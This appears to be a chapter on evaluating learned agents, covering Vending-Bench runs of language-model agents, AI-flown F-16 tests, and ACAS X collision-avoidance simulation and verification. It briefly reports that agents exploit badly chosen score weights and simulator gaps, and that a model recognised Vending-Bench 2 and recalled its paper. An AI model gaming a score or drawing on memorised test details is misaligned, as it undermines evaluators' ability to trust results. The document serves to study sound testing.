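Suppose a team has 600 minutes of simulation time and its agent wins about half its fights. The team could run 120 five-minute fights, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, or 600 one-minute fights, with a standard error of 2.0 points. If stopping after a minute shifts the win rate by 8 points, the one-minute fights have a typical total error of about 8.3 points, so the five-minute fights are more accurate. If the shift is only 2 points, the total error falls to 2.9 points and the one-minute fights are more accurate. The two options are equally accurate when the shift is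 about 4 points. But the team can't know the size of the shift without running some fights to the end.

Long tests of language models can be expensive. Andon Labs reports that a simulated year costs $104 in provider fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so six runs of Astra cost almost $5,000. According to a conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026), Vending-Bench 2 takes about 2,000 turns, while the other tests listed take 175 or fewer.

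The tester could also stop early but give credit for whatever the agent has left. In a dogfight, this could mean adding points for height, speed and fuel. Doing so would have exposed the weak position in the invented example, but someone has to decide how many metres of height are worth a second in gun position, and an agent can exploit badly chosen weights just as it can exploit a short time limit.

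Vending-Bench shows how hard it is to set these values. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products instead of using what it had in storage, and finished with no more cash than it had started with. The score counted the growing stock at full cost, whether or not anyone would buy it. AutoVend counts stock as worthless once it expires, which helps, but until then the stock counts as if it were money. One Kimi K3 agent had 2,158 unexpired units of a product with no recorded sales for weeks, and ordered 80 more.

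Vending-Bench 2 scores only the bank balance, in a test where the agent knows both this rule and the closing date. This avoids the problem of valuing stock but gives the agent a reason to let the shelves empty as the year ends. Doing so makes sense if the business is about to close, but not if it will open again the next morning.

Hiding the closing date removes that incentive. The tester can end the run each day with a small fixed probability, which makes later days count for less in the expected score, much as the discount factor did in training the dogfighting agents. With a chance of 1 in 365, runs last a year on average, but 8% end within the first month and 13% continue for more than two years. Scores will therefore vary more, so the tester will need more runs. Hiding the rules also makes it harder to tell a poor manager from one that guessed wrong about what the test rewarded. Secrecy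 may not last once the test is published. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it.

### Estimating the rest of the run

A more ambitious remedy is to predict how an unfinished fight would have ended. A team can use fights that ran to the end to estimate $V(s)$, the chance that the agent eventually wins from state $s$. It then scores each unfinished fight by $V$ of its last state, so a jet that ends up behind its enemy but slow and low might get 0.3 instead of 1.

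The prediction can be wrong, especially for a new agent that reaches positions the old ones never did. Even though Paladin's forecasts covered only a few seconds, Chappell and colleagues found that errors in predicting the opponent's movement led it to choose a different manoeuvre in 6.8% of its decisions.

The team can correct for such errors by choosing a few runs at random and letting them finish. If it stops $n$ runs early and continues $m$ of them, it can estimate the true win rate as

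$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V(s_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in \text{continued}} \left(R_j - V(s_j)\right)$$

where $R_j$ is 1 for an eventual win and 0 otherwise. Suppose the forecasts for 600 fights average 58%, but the agent wins 9 points less often than forecast in the 60 fights that continue. The corrected estimate is 49%. The better the forecasts, the less the differences vary and the fewer long runs the team needs. The choice of which runs to continue must be random, because picking the interesting ones would bring back the problems of a hand-picked sample.

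### The case for stopping early

Short tests use fewer resources and are easier to interpret. In a year-long run, one misunderstanding about a delivery can ruin the rest, and the final balance is then almost no evidence of how well the agent sets prices. To study that mistake, a tester could start many short runs on the morning of a delivery and count how often the agent waits.

Short runs can measure long-term reliability if the risk of collapse is the same every day. An agent with a 1% daily risk has a 74% chance of getting through 30 days and a 3% chance of getting through a year. With a daily risk of 0.1%, the chances are 97% and 69%. The gap between the two agents is wider after a year, but a tester can tell them apart without year-long runs. Twelve 30-day runs include almost as many days on which an agent could collapse as a one-year run, and they cost about the same.

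This shortcut fails if the risk grows as the run goes on. An agent in its sixth month has old notes, unsold stock and the results of earlier decisions, none of which exist in a fresh 30-day run. The long idle periods of o3-mini and the slowing growth in AutoVend are reasons to doubt that the risk stays constant. A tester could start some short runs from states saved in the middle of long ones, including the agent's notes and stock, but someone has to do the long runs first.

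## AI pilots in a real F-16: few flights after many simulations

The air-combat agents described so far got nearly all their scores in simulators, where it is easy to run another thousand fights. Data from real aircraft is scarce, expensive and often classified, as Dantas and colleagues note, so a live campaign may consist of a dozen flights. Since December 2022, the US Air Force and DARPA have let learned agents fly the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can control it. A safety pilot on board can take over.

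### From simulated enemies to a piloted F-16

Agents flew the X-62A 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Some practised long-range combat and others dogfighting, all against simulated opponents. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team varied the starting conditions, the opponents and the simulated weapons. The team met no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

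In September 2023 the agents fought a real F-16 with a human pilot. The deputy commandant of the Air Force's Test Pilot School said in a video, quoted by MeriTalk, that the team began with defensive starts, moved on to offensive ones and finished with the jets flying nose to nose. In the nose-to-nose tests, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the speed at which they were closing, they were just over a second from meeting.

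This order follows the danger of a collision rather than the difficulty for the agent, since a defensive start, with the enemy behind, is usually the hardest to win. The agents also changed as the starts did. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. If an agent did better nose to nose than on the defensive, the reason could be the start or the newer software.

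The safety limits also kept the agents out of some situations. Shield AI built some of the agents, and its *Autonomy for the World* lists two of the limits: stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. The winning agent in the 2020 simulated contest made much closer passes. Under that contest's damage formula, an agent that broke off at 1,000 feet would give up 36% of the damage possible in a head-on pass. The live dogfights therefore could not show whether the tactic that won in 2020 works in a real jet.

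Officials have not released the agents' wins and losses, so nobody outside the programme can judge how well the agents fight. They cited "national security" reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), and Hefron added that asking who won doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing. He has a point, since the programme's main aim was to show that a learned agent could fly a fighter safely. The published safety record is good, because the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. But even if that record covered 21 flights, and the flights were a random sample, it would be compatible with an agent that has to be switched off on 13% of flights.

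Shield AI has published the standards its agents had to meet before they flew. They were expected to kill the opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and to die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. Because each type of match has its own standard, a developer can't pass by adding more matches with easy starting positions.

### Have Remy: evading a simulated missile

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. They called the project Have Remy, after the rat in the film *Ratatouille* who controls a chef's movements. The magazine Aerospace America interviewed several participants.

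Lockheed Martin began by training dozens of agents in simplified simulations whose details changed at random from run to run, a method called domain randomisation. A simulator might, for example, pick a different aircraft weight, drag and control delay each time, so that the agent can't rely on any one set of values. Engineers hope the real jet falls within the range the agent has practised on. The best agents moved to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the live stage, which consisted of about six flights in autumn 2025.

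In the air, the crew picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet and handed over control. The agents and scenarios varied, while the aircraft and task stayed the same. The missile was simulated. A run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, so most runs could reach a natural end. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, which are individual planned trials within a flight, or about 20 per agent if divided evenly among the five agents.

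The test counted as a success if the agents flew the real jet as they had flown the simulated one, whether or not they dodged the missile. The participants agreed that the agents did so. In some scenarios no pilot could have escaped, so a survival rate would have depended heavily on how many of those the team included. Comparing the real flights with the simulated ones is a better use of six flights than estimating a survival rate, but the comparison needs a tolerance, such as a maximum difference in turn rate or height lost, because otherwise the result depends on the participants' impressions.

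Those impressions can mislead in either direction. Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but once, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, so that the crew floated out of their seats. This manoeuvre was unusual, but it is evidence of poor transfer from simulation only if the agent would have flown differently in the simulator.

### Have Heat: 27 intercepts

The missile in Have Remy was simulated, and DARPA's James Valpiani told Aerospace America in 2026 that the earlier X-62A agents had "perfect" information. Have Heat, flown in April 2026, replaced some of that information with readings from a real sensor. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet trainer, and an agent used the data to steer towards it. A human pilot flew the T-38 (AIN, *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-controlled Fighter Intercept*, 2026).

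The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, all with the same sensor, task and type of target. In its announcement, Lockheed Martin describes success as reaching "a tactical intercept position", meaning a place from which the fighter could act against its target, but does not give a required distance or angle. The company also does not say there how the starting positions varied or whether the T-38 tried to get away.

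If all 27 count as successes and were independent random draws, the zero-failure bound gives a success rate of at least

$$0.05^{1/27} \approx 0.90$$

with 95% confidence. Neither condition is assured. Lockheed Martin counted the intercepts that the agent executed, which may not be the number it attempted. If 27 successes took 30 attempts, the lower bound would fall to about 76%.

The condition about random draws is even harder to meet, because a test team normally plans its starting positions. Building up from easy geometries to hard ones is good practice when lives are at risk. Intercepts on the same flight also shared the weather, the sensor set-up and probably the target pilot. In the extreme case that every intercept on a flight succeeds or fails together, there are only eight independent results, and the bound is 69%.

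Lockheed Martin's general manager for Skunk Works, its advanced-projects division, said the flights showed that AI can "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. Twenty-seven intercepts are enough to show that AI can do this, but to support the word "reliably," the company would have to publish how many intercepts were attempted and how the starting conditions were chosen.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes another X-62A test with a perfect score. Software that keeps the aircraft within set limits passed all 14 test points in September 2024. If the test points were random draws, 14 passes would give a lower bound of 81% on the software's success rate. However, a human pilot was flying and deliberately tried to break the limits. That makes each pass more convincing than one from a routine flight, but it also makes the 14 points a poor basis for estimating how often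 the software would work in routine use.

### What real air and real sensors add

A simulator can include sensor errors, but only those that its designers thought of, and only in the sizes they chose. A small drone provides an unusually detailed example. van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to chase other drones using one camera. Their simulator gave the camera a chance of detecting a target at distance $d$ metres of

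$$P = 0.05 + 0.95\,e^{-d/150}$$

which is 73% at 50 metres and 18% at 300. Missed detections came in clusters, as they do with real cameras, and the target's apparent position and size wandered.

The simulator also delayed each detection. Delay matters because the aircraft keeps turning while the computer processes the picture. If the aircraft turns at 20 degrees a second, a delay of a tenth of a second makes the target appear 2 degrees from its real position, which is the full width of the gun cone in the 2020 contest. Despite this preparation, data arrived only 10 to 20 times a second in flight, compared with 40 to 50 in training.

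Real aerodynamics are difficult to simulate for a similar reason. Van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated how their aircraft responds to its controls from three test flights. They did not model its behaviour after a stall, and instead penalised the network in training for flying close to one. This works while the aircraft stays away from stalls, but if a gust pushes it into one, the simulator's results don't show what will happen next.

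Pilots can also notice faults that don't show up in a score. On early X-62A flights, they found that Shield AI's agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance, and the company says adding this rule to the training improved both precision and safety.

### Number, danger and surprise

Flight time is so scarce that organisers choose among proposals before they choose scenarios. The Air Force planned three research scenarios for the X-62A in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). Drawing scenarios at random from thousands of situations is hardly practical with so little flight time.

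Live tests also have to leave out dangerous conditions. Long dogfights tend to end at low altitude, but no responsible team will let an agent fight at 500 feet to learn whether it hits the ground. If a safety system corrects the agent's mistakes during a test, the result reflects the agent and the safety system together, and the agent might do much worse without it.

Surprise is hard to arrange in a live test because the opponent has agreed to the plan, knows the safety rules and wants everyone to land safely. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed non-cooperative adversaries among the things X-62A testing still lacked in 2025. Have Heat has since dealt with the lack of real sensors, another gap on that list, but a T-38 in a planned test is still very different from an enemy who is hiding.

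The newest programme, VENOM, may help with some of these limits. It is a joint Air Force and DARPA effort to convert several ordinary F-16s so that a pilot can switch between human and AI control. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the converted jets began check flights in June 2026 and that an agent flew one about a month later. DARPA (2026) announced in July that the agent had controlled the flight, but gave no combat results. With several aircraft, the programme can stage fights between groups, which is impossible with a single X-62A. The next phase will test multiple agents in combat beyond visual range. Pilots will still be on board to monitor the agents, so the limits on how dangerous a test can be will remain.

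### Letting a few flights check the simulator

A team can use a few live flights to check a simulator, then run the large randomised set of scenarios in the simulator. The simplest way to check the simulator is to fly a scenario, replay it in the simulator from the same start and compare the two.

The team's choice of comparison matters. *ASTER* (2026) tested a four-rotor drone carrying a hanging load on the same two tracks in simulation and in reality.

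| Track | Time, simulated | Time, real | Top speed, simulated | Top speed, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 0.98 s | 1.34 s | 3.83 m/s | 4.01 m/s |
| Double loop | 2.87 s | 3.14 s | 7.05 m/s | 6.63 m/s |

The simulated and real top speeds agree to within 6%, but the real single loop took 37% longer than the simulated one. Whether the simulator is good enough therefore depends on whether the claim is about speed or time. After flights with jet trainers in 2024, a professor working with Lockheed Martin (2024) said the system had done "even better in live flight than in simulation". That is good news about the agent, but it also means the simulator's predictions were off.

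The team can also correct the simulated success rate in the same way as the forecasts for unfinished fights, by adding the average difference between the live runs and their simulated replays. Suppose an agent succeeds in 92% of 10,000 random simulated intercepts. It then flies 27 of them, chosen at random, in the real aircraft and succeeds in 23. The replays succeed in the same 23 and two more. The correction is −2/27, or about −7 points, so the estimate becomes 85%, with a standard error of 5.0 points. The live flights alone would also give 85%, but with a standard error of 6.8 points. Ten million more simulated runs would barely reduce the corrected estimate's standard error, because nearly all of it comes from having only 27 flights.

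Even if all 27 replays matched, the simulator could still be wrong about the outcomes of up to 10.5% of intercepts, so the replays can't confirm a simulated failure rate of one in 1,000. Flights are more informative when engineers use them to check the simulator's component models. One intercept yields thousands of readings of turn rate, lost speed and sensor delay. If the simulator predicts these well at many heights and speeds, engineers have reason to trust it for new starting positions that involve the same physics.

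That trust applies only to the conditions in which the aircraft flew. Flights above 10,000 feet can't show whether a simulator accurately models a fight just above the ground, and flights against a cooperative target can't show whether it accurately models an enemy's decisions. During Have Remy, Lockheed Martin's engineers recreated the agents' live behaviour in simulation, which helped them find and fix faults within hours. But if a team adjusts its simulator until it reproduces a flight, it needs a new flight to test the adjusted version.

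An agent that practises billions of times in a simulator will also find and exploit whatever the simulator gets wrong. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*) that the AI consistently beat human pilots in early simulations, which had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added those rules before the live flights. A simulator could have this gap and still predict a gentle agent's flights perfectly, because that agent would never pull hard enough to reveal it. Each new agent may therefore need its own live flights, including some in situations where it flies differently from the previous agent.

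## Aircraft collision avoidance: millions of encounters drawn from a model

The F-16 teams had few flights and no list of the situations their agents would meet. Engineers who build collision-avoidance systems for airliners have radar recordings of how aircraft approach each other, collected over millions of flight hours. They build a statistical model from these recordings, draw millions of encounters from it, and simulate each one with and without the system.

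ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is the main system they have tested this way. It is the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which came into wide use in the mid-1990s. Both systems track nearby aircraft. Typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, they issue the pilot an instruction called a resolution advisory, such as to climb, descend or level off.

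### A table of costs

TCAS follows rules that people wrote. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and picks the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough vertical separation. ACAS X instead looks up its advisory in a table that a computer calculated in advance.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. For vertical advisories, five variables describe the situation: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. Engineers divide these variables into steps, which gives a finite number of states. They then specify how likely each state is to lead to each other state, allowing for random accelerations by the other aircraft and a random delay before the pilot responds. They also set a large penalty for a near-collision and small penalties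 for issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert.

The computer starts at the moment of collision and works backwards. For each state $s$ and advisory $a$ it calculates

$$C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} C(s',a')$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $P$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. In flight, ACAS X picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the states the aircraft might be in given its imperfect sensors.

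Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If waiting carries a 0.5% risk of near-collision and climbing a 0.1% risk, the expected penalty is 50 for waiting and 11 for climbing, so ACAS X issues the alert. If waiting carries a risk of only 0.005%, its expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than the penalty for the alert alone, so ACAS X issues no alert.

ACAS X only just counts as a learned agent in the sense used here. Optimisation produced its policy, but people wrote the model of how aircraft move, chose the penalties, and spent 15 months tuning the logic, partly by hand. It did not learn by trial and error, and its table stays fixed in service. Because ACAS X only advises, testing it means testing the system and a pilot together. The version most similar to the neural networks in earlier sections is a prototype of ACAS Xu, the variant for drones,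 in which researchers trained networks to reproduce the table in much less memory.

### From radar tracks to simulated encounters

US engineers built their main encounter model from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, adapted the method using more than 12 million flight hours of European recordings. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes the resulting model and the tests of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners.

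EUROCONTROL started with about 1.6 million recorded pairs of aircraft. For its safety model, it kept 22,876 that passed within half a nautical mile horizontally and might have triggered an advisory. Where TCAS had issued an advisory, analysts removed its effect from the track so that the "without the system" runs would not include manoeuvres TCAS had caused.

Next, the analysts fit a probability distribution to features such as altitude, speed, turn rate and climb rate. These features depend on one another. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would produce airliners at cruising speed just above the runway. A Bayesian network avoids this by recording which variables depend directly on which others:

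$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P\left(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i\right)$$

The computer might draw an altitude first, then a speed from those recorded at that altitude, then a climb rate consistent with both. In the US method, one network generates the starting state of both aircraft, and another generates their changes in turn, climb and speed over time. If a controller is in contact with the aircraft, the model draws both paths jointly, because the controller's instructions link them. If the aircraft are flying visually without a controller, it draws the paths separately.

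Very few recorded encounters have an appreciable risk of collision, so EUROCONTROL's safety model gives every encounter it generates a horizontal miss distance of less than 500 feet. Advisories from TCAS and ACAS Xa are vertical and hardly change that distance, so whether the aircraft come too close depends only on their vertical separation.

The simulator runs each encounter with neither aircraft responding to advisories, then again with the system. It counts a near mid-air collision whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. EUROCONTROL ran TCAS and ACAS Xa on the same encounters, so the comparison was paired.

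Engineers had tested TCAS partly on hand-picked scenarios, such as manoeuvres timed to create worst cases (Drumm, 1996). By the time of TCAS version 7.1, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) was drawing 500,000 encounters from the US model.

### The risk ratio

The main safety score is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near-collision with the system})}{P(\text{near-collision without it})}$$

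Suppose 100,000 simulated encounters produce 4,000 near-collisions without the system. With it, 120 of those still happen, and 80 new ones occur in encounters that would have ended safely. The risk ratio is 200/4,000, or 5%. Of this, 3 percentage points are unresolved risk, which the system failed to remove, and 2 are induced risk, which it created. The system reduces near-collisions by 95% overall, but the induced cases should be examined separately because they can reveal a fault in its logic.

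A risk ratio depends on the encounter model and the assumed pilot behavior as well as on the system. Katz and colleagues cite an analysis in which TCAS cut the risk by a factor of about 62, a risk ratio of 1.6%, when both aircraft had it and both pilots responded. EUROCONTROL's figure for the same situation is below 0.2%. Comparing TCAS's risk ratio from one model with ACAS X's from another would not show which system is safer.

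### ACAS X against TCAS

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces US results for a development version of ACAS Xa. The safety rows give near-collisions per 10,000 encounters.

| US encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the US radar model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | −20% |
| A larger safety set | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | −17% |
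| Vertical chases | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | −54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | −52% |

The samples had to be large because near-collisions are so rare. Ten thousand draws from the US radar model would have produced about two near-collisions with either system. If every encounter had equal weight, the six million draws produced roughly 1,300 with TCAS and 1,040 with ACAS Xa. That difference is more than five standard errors, even without accounting for pairing.

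In Europe, EUROCONTROL compared TCAS and ACAS Xa on 9 million safety encounters. Without any system, the weighted total was 3,835 near-collisions. With TCAS, it was about 188, a risk ratio of 4.9%. With ACAS Xa, it was about 142 (3.7%) if the other aircraft broadcast its position by ADS-B, a system based on satellite navigation, and about 161 (4.2%) if it did not.

ACAS Xa did not improve on TCAS in every class of encounter. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system, the risk ratio rose from 0.36% with TCAS to between 0.40% and 0.46% with ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL used Neyman's method of drawing within classes. It drew 6.6 million of its 9 million encounters from this class, enough to detect such a small difference, then weighted the results by the class's true share of traffic.

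The organisation kept drawing encounters until a difference was statistically significant or its computing time ran out. Stopping at the first significant result makes it more likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for a real one, but this difference is probably real because the analysts traced it to a specific fault. When one aircraft was following another up or down, ACAS Xa sometimes issued a level-off instruction that took one aircraft through the other's altitude.

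ACAS Xa reduced alerts much more than it reduced risk. In replays of recorded European encounters, TCAS issued 1,624 advisories and ACAS Xa issued 638, a drop of about 60%. On encounters drawn from a model of everyday traffic, the drop was only 45%. That 15-point gap is far larger than the sampling error on 200,000 draws. One possible reason for it is that aircraft without a collision-avoidance system appeared in 59% of the model's encounters and 50% of the recorded ones, and ACAS Xa prevented fewer alerts in encounters with them.

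Fewer alerts also meant fewer corrective advisories when aircraft passed very close together. In 86 such encounters from the radar data, TCAS issued no corrective advisory in 2 and ACAS Xa issued none in 13, so ACAS Xa missed the European target of advisories in at least 95% of cases. Two working groups of the standards bodies accepted this in exchange for fewer alerts and less risk. In the simulations, the missing advisories added little collision risk, which supports that decision, but EUROCONTROL still recommended warning crews about these cases.

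### Traffic that the recordings missed

Nine million encounters drawn from the model contain no more information about European traffic than the 22,876 recorded encounters used to build it. If ten of those recorded encounters were vertical chases, that count would have a standard error of about three, so the true share could easily be a third higher or lower. Drawing another nine million encounters would not reduce this uncertainty, and error bars based on the number of draws leave it out.

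A model can also miss a kind of encounter almost entirely. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory. EUROCONTROL says the previous European model did not adequately account for such encounters. Engineers learned from accidents that they needed to test for them separately, and later built a special set of vertical chases to do so. ACAS Xa does better than TCAS on that set.

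Air traffic also changes over time. EUROCONTROL's recordings date from 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018, and the tests included no future scenarios. Its control centre in Maastricht reported that aircraft now fly higher and at more varied speeds than when the older models were built, and that the number of navigation points in its system had grown from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in ten years. There may be no recordings of new kinds of aircraft, and Katz and colleagues say modellers must then rely on expert knowledge.

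### Pilots who do as they are told

The standard simulated pilot waits five seconds after the first advisory, then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, this moves the aircraft about 460 feet. A pilot who waits ten seconds moves it about 335 feet. Each further second of delay reduces that distance by 25 feet, a quarter of the vertical distance that defines a near-collision.

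Some pilots don't follow the advisory. When one of two pilots ignored it in EUROCONTROL's simulations, the risk ratio for two equipped aircraft rose from below 0.2% to 3.9% with TCAS and 2.1% with ACAS Xa. Whether pilots comply therefore affects the risk far more than the choice of system does. EUROCONTROL calculated that between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, ACAS Xa's advantage when a pilot ignores the advisory outweighs its extra induced risk if more than one pilot in 18 does so. Operational studies suggest that the real share is higher. The threshold is approximate because the calculation uses the advantage measured across all altitudes.

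A simulation could get pilots' average response right and still get the risk wrong. Londner and Moss point out in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that the usual models treat all encounters alike. If pilots are least likely to respond when a response matters most, a simulation that spreads failures to respond evenly across encounters will understate the risk. Londner and Moss used radar recordings of real advisories to build a model in which the pilot's response depends on the encounter.

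### Seventy seconds

A EUROCONTROL encounter lasts about 70 seconds, from a minute before the closest approach to ten seconds after it. Stopping there is much less likely to leave the outcome unclear than stopping in the middle of a dogfight. The aircraft have passed and are moving apart, so the simulation has already recorded whether they came too close, and nobody has to guess from their positions.

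Some consequences still fall outside the window. A pilot who climbs to avoid one aircraft may meet another. In the recorded encounters with unequipped aircraft, ACAS Xa caused 99 vertical deviations of more than 300 feet, compared with 71 for TCAS. Because encounters with a third aircraft are rare, EUROCONTROL expects the additional deviations to cause less than one extra advisory in 12 million flight hours, but it also had too few recordings to model these encounters.

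Unnecessary alerts can raise the risk in later encounters, because a pilot who receives many may start to ignore them. A single 70-second run cannot include this effect, so the evaluators count alerts separately. The fall in alerts may therefore improve safety more than the risk ratio shows.

### Searching for near-collisions

Random draws estimate how often ACAS X fails, but they are a slow way to find examples for engineers to study. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find the most likely route from a given start to a near-collision. Importance sampling also favours dangerous encounters, but it is used to estimate a rate.

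The method turns the test into a game for a second learning program, which controls the chance events in the simulator. In these tests, the chance events were the pilots' own manoeuvres when they were not obeying an advisory. The program's total reward for a run is

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if a near-collision occurs} \\ -d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability density of the manoeuvres at step $t$ according to the encounter model, $R$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft. The $-d$ term rewards near misses, so the search can improve before it finds a failure. The logarithms penalise unlikely manoeuvres. Without them, the program could simply have one pilot swerve into the other at the last moment.

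The program picks the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, which determine what the pilots do next, and returns more often to the sequences that have scored well. It does not need access to the internals of ACAS X.

Lee and colleagues searched for near-collisions from 100 two-aircraft starting conditions and found them in 18 cases. Random sampling with the same computing time on a laptop found none. It did find roughly 1,000 in the six-million-encounter test, but it needs far more runs. Because the search program steered every encounter towards a near-collision, the 18% can't be read as a failure rate.

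In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilots responded, so one aircraft began its climb from below the other and flew straight towards it. In a search with three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages about which should climb and which should descend. They ended up with identical instructions and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

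The team also looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. The search from 2,700 starts found 28 such paths, from ten of the starts. It found 39 paths, from 22 starts, in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. In some of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft was climbing or descending fast and TCAS alerted the pilots earlier than ACAS X did. ACAS X issues fewer alerts partly because it alerts later, so a designer can't remove these failures without accepting some additional alerts.

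Whether a failure matters depends on how likely it is, and the search relies on the encounter model for that likelihood, as random sampling does. Lee and colleagues judged that pilots would make some of the sudden manoeuvres even less often than the model predicted, partly because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that warn pilots to look for the other aircraft.

### Proofs about the neural networks

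Test runs can't prove a "never" claim, but for the neural-network version of ACAS Xu, researchers proved some mathematically.

A network trained to imitate the table only approximates it, so it might give a different advisory near the boundary between two choices. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the compressed system had to be checked again to confirm that it still had the required safety properties.

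*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program for such checks and tried it on the prototype. A property links a range of inputs to a condition on the outputs. One example from Katz and colleagues is that the network always advises an upward manoeuvre if both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below. The program searches for an input that breaks the property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many positions and speeds in the range.

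The difficulty comes from the network's units, which output $\max(0, x)$, so each is either off or passes its input through. Once it is fixed which units are on, the whole network reduces to linear equations, but 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible on–off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex first solves the linear part of the problem while ignoring the on–off rule, then calculates limits on what each unit can receive. These limits often show that a unit must be on, or must be off, throughout the range. It splits the problem into cases only for the remaining units.

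*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the researchers used this method to verify "various properties" of the prototype, a family of 45 networks with 300 units each.

But each property concerns the advisory that a network gives for one set of inputs. It does not cover the sequence of advisories in an encounter, sensor errors or a pilot who responds late. A network could satisfy every property and still be involved in a near-collision, so the proofs can't replace the risk ratio. The proofs also depend on somebody thinking of the right properties, much as a hand-picked suite depends on somebody thinking of the right scenarios.

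### In service and in 2026

The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, and EUROCONTROL recommended ACAS Xa for European use in 2022. The accepted system uses the table. Katz and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes. Researchers still use the ACAS Xu networks as a reference case. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the checking method to the networks used for images, cites them as evidence that the method can work on real systems.

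During development, the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters and used them to correct and validate the simulator, not to estimate the risk of collision. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in ordinary traffic, which showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes. Monitoring continues in service, because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory. Analysts can use these messages to check whether real encounters and pilots still resemble the simulated ones.

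Regulators still require TCAS, and Katz and colleagues expect it to stay in use long after ACAS X arrives. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in the world in nine years. Katz and colleagues say TCAS worked as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to extend ACAS X to helicopters. The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, is also meant for new kinds of aircraft. NASA has tested it on about 7 million simulated encounters with cargo drones and 3.5 million with other new aircraft. The simulated pilots could take up to 19 seconds to respond, almost four times the standard delay.

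The traffic may soon change again. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US Congress reached a deal on a bill that would require all aircraft that must broadcast their position by ADS-B, including military ones, to also receive other aircraft's broadcasts. If pilots can see more of the traffic around them, they will probably resolve some conflicts before ACAS X needs to act. The remaining encounters would then differ from those in the old radar recordings, and modellers would need new recordings.

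## Self-driving cars: scenario catalogues, random traffic and searched-for crashes

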